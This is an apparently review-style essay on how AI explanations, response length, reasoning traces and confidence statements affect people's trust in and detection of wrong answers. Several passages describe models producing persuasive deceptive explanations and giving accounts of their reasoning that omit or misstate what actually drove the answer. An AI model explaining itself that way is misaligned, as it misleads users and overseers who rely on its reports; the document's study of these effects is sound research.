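*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that medium-length explanations worked best. In the study, 24 professionals judged a model's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each response gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight responses were right. In the other seven, the researchers kept the analysis unchanged but put an error in the conclusion.

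The researchers divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three equal groups by length. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The advantage of medium length is based on very few questions. Each question had a response of only one length, so the seven wrong responses average two or three per length. The results would look the same if the planted errors in the medium responses happened to be easier to notice. The intervals for medium and long wrong responses also overlap considerably. Friedman and colleagues allowed for differences in difficulty in their statistical model, but with so few questions, this adjustment can't reliably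 separate the effect of length from the effect of differences between the questions.

The kind of error may also matter. The mistake was always in the conclusion, so participants could find it by comparing the last line with the analysis. Models also make errors in the middle of an argument or start from a false fact, and explanations of a different length might help people notice those. The experiment had no group without explanations and did not measure confidence, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people are more confident in longer text. It suggests that the relation between length and error detection may not be linear.

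People's preferences for longer responses follow a similar pattern. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and automated ratings of models' responses in several languages, people slightly preferred longer responses. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when one response was more than 100 words longer than the other. The researchers suspect that some of the longest responses contained gibberish. These preferences don't necessarily reflect confidence, since someone can find a longer response more useful without thinking it more likely to be right.

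Length may even be a sign of uncertainty. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four models were more uncertain when they gave longer responses. Many of these responses should have been only a few words long, but the model lacked the key fact and repeated the question or went off topic. The result may therefore not apply to a paragraph of explanation that follows a short answer. Where it does apply, people who trust longer responses more are putting more trust in the responses the model is less certain about.

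The case against long explanations is therefore strongest for the ones models write in practice. When models write more, people become more confident, and there is moderate evidence that the extra text doesn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. These experiments don't show that adding words raises confidence when the claims stay the same, and they don't establish an ideal length.

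### Answers with and without an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a design closer to the one described above. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice questions, reading one response from a fictional AI system called Theta before answering each. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

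The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was. They then deleted the explanations to make the answer-only versions. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's accuracy |
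|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations mostly made people agree more often with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. On average, they raised agreement by about 9 percentage points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones. Without sources, the increase was larger for right answers (11 points, compared with 4.6 for wrong ones), but with sources it was larger for wrong answers (8.7 points, compared with 6.5 for right ones).

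The rise from 78.2% to 82.8% is weak evidence on its own. With 308 responses in each condition, its standard error is roughly 3 points, so chance could produce a difference of that size. The larger rise with sources is in the same direction, which strengthens the case that explanations increase overreliance.

When responses included an explanation, people found wrong answers as well justified as right ones. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Without sources, explanations raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wrote a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% when the answer was right and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

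Confidence also rose, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. People were rating their confidence in their own final answers, including those that differed from Theta's, so the ratings do not directly measure *human confidence* in the model's answers.

### How difficult questions affect the result

When people saw only Theta's answers, they agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions based on books of surprising facts and tested them on 50 people who had no help. They kept the 12 that fewer than half of these people answered correctly, because they wanted participants to need the model.

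On a two-choice question that only 40% of people get right, 60% would agree with a wrong answer even if they ignored the model. The 82.8% therefore includes many people who already believed the wrong answer, not just those Theta misled. The researchers didn't ask people for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so they couldn't separate the two groups. Comparing the conditions with and without explanations is safer because both used the same questions.

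These results also depend on Theta's low accuracy. If people responded in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, their own accuracy would be 62.7% with its answers alone, 69.2% with sources and 72.1% with explanations. By the same calculation, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than sources alone once the model was right about 75% of the time, although people would still accept more of its wrong answers with explanations. However, people might treat a more accurate model differently, especially if they had learned its record.

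### Persuasive explanations

Participants who can judge the question for themselves might be harder to sway. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people a table of facts about a person and asked them to decide either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only this, and three others also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations had similar average lengths, so length is unlikely to explain differences between those three groups.

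People followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the somewhat persuasive version was not quite significant, and making the explanation extremely persuasive did not increase reliance further. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance occurred when the model was wrong.

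The lack of a change in accuracy doesn't rule out a small effect. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss a gain that small, or a loss of the same size.

Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations substantially changed what they call confidence calibration. They measured how strongly people's accuracy rose with their confidence in their own decisions. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined earlier. The result suggests that explanations didn't make people better or worse at knowing when they were right, but it doesn't show whether explanations made them too confident on average.

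The procedure may also have limited people's confidence. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could work out how often the model failed. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact rarely gets such feedback. This is one reason to take the result seriously for repeated decisions at work but not to apply it to a single question.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes another experiment, which tested whether the content of an explanation matters at all. The judge had to estimate the size of the error in a program's forecast of a household's electricity use. In one condition it saw the right explanation of the forecast, and in another it saw a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

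| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

However, the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so this is not evidence about people, and the effect is small. Confidence was significantly higher with the real explanation than with none, but the increase with the placebo narrowly missed significance. The method is still useful, because if a placebo raised people's confidence as much as a relevant explanation of the same length, the explanation's content could not be responsible for the increase.

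### Deceptive explanations

A model can write an explanation for a false answer as readily as for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much such explanations add to a false label's effect on people's beliefs. They had GPT-3 complete "This is true because" or "This is false because" for news headlines and trivia, whether or not the label was right. The 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI's response and could revise their ratings. One group saw only labels, and another saw labels with explanations.

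A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation's added effect was a little under half the size of the label's. This is good evidence that explanations can strengthen belief in wrong answers, because the control group saw the same kind of false label without an explanation.

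Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Length is an unlikely cause, since the two kinds did not differ significantly in word count or reading level. But the difference doesn't prove that the deceptive text was more convincing, because people may have had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who already gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one.

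The researchers chose the explanations from a larger set, keeping those closest in meaning to the headlines and least repetitive. They wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best, so the results are better evidence of what a determined deceiver could achieve than of the effect of a chatbot's accidental errors.

### Trust in a single reply

*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations had almost no effect on trust. In the study, 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. They saw responses in 11 styles. Some had no explanation, some explained the headline before or after giving it, and some gave a deliberately false reason. When people rated the responses one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between styles, and most people somewhat or strongly agreed that they trusted the assistant,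 whatever the style.

The differences were clear when the same people ranked the responses side by side. They ranked responses with an explanation above those that merely claimed careful thought, and sincere explanations above false ones. Users usually see only one reply, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. But post-training often relies on side-by-side comparisons, so it could reward a kind of explanation that makes little difference to someone reading a single reply.

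The result does not directly conflict with the other experiments. Headlines have no right answer, so the experiment could not test whether people trust wrong ones. Trust in an assistant is also broader than confidence in a particular answer. Average ratings were already near 4 out of 5, so an explanation could not raise them much.

Together, the experiments support the claim that adding an explanation makes people more likely to accept a factual answer, including a wrong one. This evidence is stronger than the evidence about length, because Kim and colleagues and Danry and colleagues both compared explanations with answers alone. The evidence is weaker for *human confidence* in the strict sense, meaning the probability people assign to the model being right. Steyvers and colleagues asked for that probability, but even their shortest version stated how sure the model was. None of these experiments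 compares that probability for a plain answer and for the same answer with an ordinary explanation.

### What kind of detail helps

Extra detail can help people if it lets them check the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. We would expect this pattern if sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and explanations did not produce it.

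Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were still right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links and didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with.

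The benefit also depends on the quality of the sources. Theta's links usually led to accurate information, so they often contradicted its wrong answers. In a review of earlier experiments, Biswas and Lin note that access to sources may help people identify errors, but citations can also raise trust when they barely support the claim. An accurate source doesn't help someone who treats the link itself as proof.

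Readers can also be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself, as three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. One example was an explanation that put more than two-thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. When wrong answers had no explanation, agreement averaged about 73%.

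The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. The contradictions also failed to deter a surprising number of people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), in its review of related work, describes people as largely sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent, but less sensitive to whether they are correct. Such readers would have little reason to doubt a wrong explanation that never contradicts itself.

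More direct information about a response's weaknesses can have a larger effect. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed crowd workers pairs of responses in which one was better supported or more complete. The workers chose the one they trusted more, then chose again after reading truthful notes about both, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that a response had no traceable origin. They chose the better response 84 times out of 300 before reading the notes and 165 times out of 300 afterwards.

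The notes nearly told people which response to prefer, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much ordinary explanations would help. It also depends heavily on a few people, because six of the 21 workers completed all five sets of questions and so made 180 of the 300 choices. Even with the notes, workers failed to choose the better response almost half the time. In their comments, some said they preferred a response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

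Showing people the evidence for each claim doesn't always change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists the claims in a model's answer to a scholarly question, with the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but neither their reliance nor their confidence changed significantly. The researchers suggest that participants who were short of time made few edits even when they had doubts.

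People may become more confident even when extra detail has not helped them. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using follow-up requests, such as for a step-by-step explanation or sources. In 47 repeated attempts, participants changed their answer only three times, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because they had more information or because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The study was small, and because it had no control group, simply answering a second time may have raised participants' confidence.

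The effect of detail therefore depends on the kind of detail. Accurate sources and truthful notes about a response's limits can help people reject wrong answers if they read them and have time to act on them. A more detailed argument for the same answer helps less, because a model can give equally plausible details for a wrong answer.

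## Testing the effect of showing a model's reasoning

The explanations in the previous section's experiments were mostly arguments for an answer the model had already chosen. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and may show uncertainty, but it can help a reader only if it at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer and the reader notices its errors.

### What users see

Users of the best-known products rarely see a model's full reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead. ChatGPT users typically have to open a drop-down panel to read it, according to *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). Full traces are available mainly from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run.

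Full traces are also hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces as harder to understand and more tiring than summaries or post-hoc explanations of them. Eight of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) still reviewed traces sometimes or often, but such a small and specialised group is weak evidence of what ordinary users do.

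### Whether a trace reports what produced the answer

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually determined the answer. A reasoning trace can affect the answer and still omit other things that influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning.

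Hao and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning trace directly. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had one item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then added a reason for omitting that item to the trace, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were absurd, such as a hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

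| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Absurd | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Absurd | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Absurd | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without an inserted reason, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the trace clearly influenced the answer. The later explanations usually gave a different reason, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. This is evidence against the explanations more than against the traces, because anyone reading the full trace would have found the real reason there. However, the inserted reasons were artificial, and Qwen3-235B did give the plausible ones in most cases.

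A trace can also mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* reports that researchers could often read the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B from activity inside the network well before the text suggested that the model had decided. The gap was largest on simpler questions. This fits the finding by Datta and colleagues that models often write a good deal after their answer has stopped changing. But when a model backtracked or had a sudden "aha" moment in the text, its internal state usually shifted sharply too. Such moments may therefore reflect real doubt, even if much of the surrounding text plays no part in reaching the answer.

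*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of models' explanations. It starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model says that a patient has heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer should be more likely to expect a different answer for a patient who is much younger but otherwise the same.

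Mayne and colleagues built 7,000 such pairs of questions from real data on subjects including health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

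If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes 5 of the 20 errors in every 100 predictions, which counts as a gain of 25%. Across 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

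Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and the reason it gave was a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve.

These results don't show that people can use the information, because all the predictors were language models. Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from judging whether its answer is right. For example, an explanation might accurately describe how a model based a diagnosis on age when it should have used something else.

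### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's reasoning traces helps people judge if its answers are correct. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects, but the researchers expected most of the problems to be too hard for them. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. For each problem, participants said whether DeepSeek-R1's answer was right, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

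The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summary and the arguments.

The table shows how often people accepted the answers. The published figures correspond to between 184 and 192 judgements per condition, slightly fewer than the 200 that 25 people would provide.

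| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 12.5 points | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.3% | 16.7 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

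Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. They also conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The figures don't support this contrast. A full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. In a second version of the results, based on slightly different numbers of responses, acceptance of wrong answers did not rise (54.2% without a trace and 54.0% with one). People who saw a trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw both sides of the argument, and they made correct judgements equally often.

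Traces also did not increase *false trust*, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 105 answers, of which 49 were wrong (47%). Those who saw a trace accepted 126, of which 53 were wrong (42%). False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, although Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the answer alone had the highest rate. They suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't judge an answer without an explanation, but this implies that the explanations gave them some basis for judging.

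People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, which matters most when a mistake would do serious harm. Overall, they judged as many answers correctly with both arguments as with a trace, but that tie depends on half the answers being wrong. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 73% of its answers correctly with a trace and 66% with both arguments.

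The study is too small to show which of the two works better, or even that either helps. The difference in acceptance between right and wrong answers grew by 13 points with each, but the standard error of that increase is about 10 points, even if every judgement is treated as independent. In a regression in the appendix, people judged significantly better with both arguments than with the answer alone, but in a simpler comparison there, the estimated improvement ranges from −2.6 to +17.0 points.

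Palod and colleagues also divided the judgements by whether people thought they could solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

| What came with the answer | Might solve it, given time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 64.0% | 56.7% |

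People who could not solve the problem depend on the model most, and they did best with full traces. Their false trust was also lowest with full traces, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with both arguments and 54.3% with the answer alone. People who said they immediately knew the answer did best with no explanation, but this group's figures for traces and for both arguments appear to come from only about a dozen judgements each.

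The most useful evidence against traces comes from asking participants, after each judgement, whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of traces and 83% of one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. The published percentages are enough to calculate how many answers people accepted in each case.

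| Rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer. They were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they found the trace unhelpful, perhaps because they had noticed something wrong in it or couldn't follow it. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

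### A larger study of traces and summaries

Fernandes and colleagues ran a bigger experiment and registered their predictions in advance. They had 559 people solve ten logic problems of the kind used in American law-school admission tests, with an AI chat window beside each problem. One group received only the AI's answers. Another also received a summary of its reasoning. A third saw a full trace of the reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI was right on exactly five of the ten, but did not tell participants this.

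| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average confidence in own answers | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| AUC of that confidence | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |

Summaries raised trust by a small but statistically significant amount, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. They did not improve performance, and the sample is large enough to make this null result informative, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2. Summaries also made no detectable difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups, so the comparison is fair.

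People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups but thought they had done just as well. They overestimated their scores by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers. It isn't clear that the trace caused this. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. It was right as often as GPT-5 on these problems, but it may have written less clearly or made mistakes that were easier to believe. This group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that hiding the answer should have encouraged people to think for themselves, but it also allowed them to finish a problem without seeing the answer.

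Participants' comments suggest that long traces could do harm by leading people to rely more on the AI's answers. About 35% of those who saw full traces described taking their answers mainly from the AI, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. In the full-trace group, 21% said they had worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's, compared with 29% in the summary group. Another 10% of the full-trace group complained that the text was too long or confusing, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down".

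The people who saw traces or summaries also rated their confidence in the AI's answer to each problem, which is close to *human confidence* in the strict sense. Their ratings averaged 78% with full traces and 77% with summaries, far too high given that the AI was right only half the time. But the researchers had selected problems that were unusually hard for the AI. They also did not ask the answer-only group for this rating, so it is unclear whether seeing the reasoning raised people's confidence.

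The two studies found opposite results for full traces, possibly because the tasks differed. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't solve the problems, so even a confusing trace gave them more to judge by than the answer alone. Participants in the larger study could often reason through a problem themselves, and may have done less of this when they could read the model's reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

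### Errors in the reasoning and how confident it sounds

Showing a model's reasoning can expose a wrong answer only if readers notice the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

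| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust in the system, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, and some of their reports were probably guesses, since 15.5% also reported an error when the reasoning was sound. A missing step is harder to notice than a false statement because there is nothing on the page to object to. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Park and colleagues, using GPT-5.2 as the judge, found that omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning of six models that handle images and text. Readers may therefore be worst at noticing the kind of mistake they encounter most often.

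People who overlooked an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as people who read sound reasoning. Those who spotted one gave it 1.99. It is uncertain whether spotting an error lowered trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have read more critically.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded confident. Trust and agreement with the verdict barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people less critical. However, these percentages appear to cover both flawed reasoning and reasoning without errors, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed reasoning. A confident tone may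 therefore have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any, as well as worse at finding real ones.

A single sentence about how certain the model is can also change whether people accept its answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to judge a model's answers to six factual questions. The reasoning was correct for half the questions and flawed for the rest. It ended with a statement that the model was certain, a statement that it was hesitant, or neither.

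| What varied | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| "Certain" statement | 96% |
| No statement | 91% |
| "Hesitant" statement | 84% |

The model's statement about its certainty made at least as much difference as a mistake in the reasoning, even though the researchers had assigned the statement without regard to whether the reasoning was correct. People were also more confident in their decisions when the model claimed to be certain. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request, but each of these groups had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

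People accepted answers with flawed reasoning less often, but this is not necessarily an improvement. In Sun, Wei and colleagues' example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches that answer. Someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a correct answer. If the other questions followed this pattern, the experiment shows that people respond to bad reasoning, but not that reasoning helps them reject wrong answers.

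The layout of the reasoning may affect how easily people find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's work on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning better helped them detect and locate errors. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors in sound reasoning, and had high trust and little willingness to check. Choosing a format by what users prefer could therefore make the model's mistakes harder to find.

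## Why a detailed explanation persuades: the halo effect and other accounts

An explanation often makes people more willing to accept a model's answer, even a wrong one, but the experiments described so far reveal little about why. A common suggestion is the halo effect, in which readers impressed by good writing assume that the facts are equally good. Psychologists first studied this effect in people's ratings of other people, and they have since proposed several other reasons why explanations persuade. The cause matters in practice because plainer prose should help if readers are swayed by polish, but it won't if they are counting reasons.

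### The halo effect in ratings of people

Thorndike (1920) described the halo effect in superiors' ratings of army officers. The superiors had firm instructions to judge physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently, but the ratings still rose and fell together. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, gives Thorndike's correlations for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. A correlation of 0 would mean that two ratings were unrelated, and 1 that they matched perfectly.

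| Qualities rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and physique | 0.51 |
| Intelligence and leadership | 0.58 |
| Intelligence and character | 0.64 |

Eight judges rated the cadets, and their ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of a man as generally good or inferior and let that feeling influence each separate judgement.

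But intelligent cadets may really be better leaders. Researchers call a correlation between the qualities themselves *true halo*, and a correlation that the rater adds *illusory halo*. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe the same difficulty in marking written work, where scores on separate criteria correlate partly because they all describe one performance.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out a less obvious way for ratings to correlate. A football player may like hearty men and find muscular ones good-looking, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean ones good-looking. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men lean, each rater's judgements of likeability and looks will correlate even if neither influences the other. Correlations therefore can't prove a halo effect, and proving one requires an experiment.

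Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a marked accent. In one he was friendly and said he encouraged discussion in class. In the other he was cold and said he allowed little discussion, since he knew more than his students. Each of 118 students watched one of the interviews and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

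Liking averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly over his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

The lecturer might simply have smiled more when he was playing the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the versions. The silent films couldn't be used to check his accent, and with so few students the test could have missed a modest difference.

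The students did not notice the effect. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original group whether liking the lecturer had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his other qualities had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, although the experimenters had changed only his manner. If people are this poor at noticing such an influence, a user's statement that an answer's style did not affect their judgment is weak evidence.

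Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their general impression to guess at a quality they know little about. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgement of something they can observe for themselves, as it did with the accent. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. A halo can therefore affect how people judge a text, but the halo in this experiment came from the supposed author, and a model's would have to come from the writing itself.

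Not every flattering description creates a halo. In a later experiment, reported in *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who expected a lecturer to be warm rated him as a more effective teacher than students who expected him to be cold. Their ratings did not depend on whether they thought he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education.

Later critics mostly objected to using correlations to measure halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. Only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between the ratings, so those correlations are a poor guide to what the raters saw. Some studies found ratings that were less correlated than the qualities themselves. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* suggests that these raters may show an ordinary halo effect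 but also make inaccurate judgements, which weaken the correlation. Suppose two qualities have a true correlation of 0.60, the halo effect raises it to 0.70, and random mistakes then cut it by 30%, to 0.49. Someone who compared 0.49 with 0.60 would wrongly conclude that there was no halo.

*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviewed this research and judged all the main elements of the traditional idea of halo error "either wrong or problematic". It urged applied researchers to stop using halo indices as outcome measures. The criticism weakens Thorndike's evidence more than Nisbett and Wilson's, because the latter two compared two versions of the same man instead of inferring the effect from a correlation.

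### Two halos for language models

When applied to language models, the term "halo effect" can mean either inferring that polished prose is factually accurate or expecting a model that succeeds at hard tasks to succeed at easy ones.

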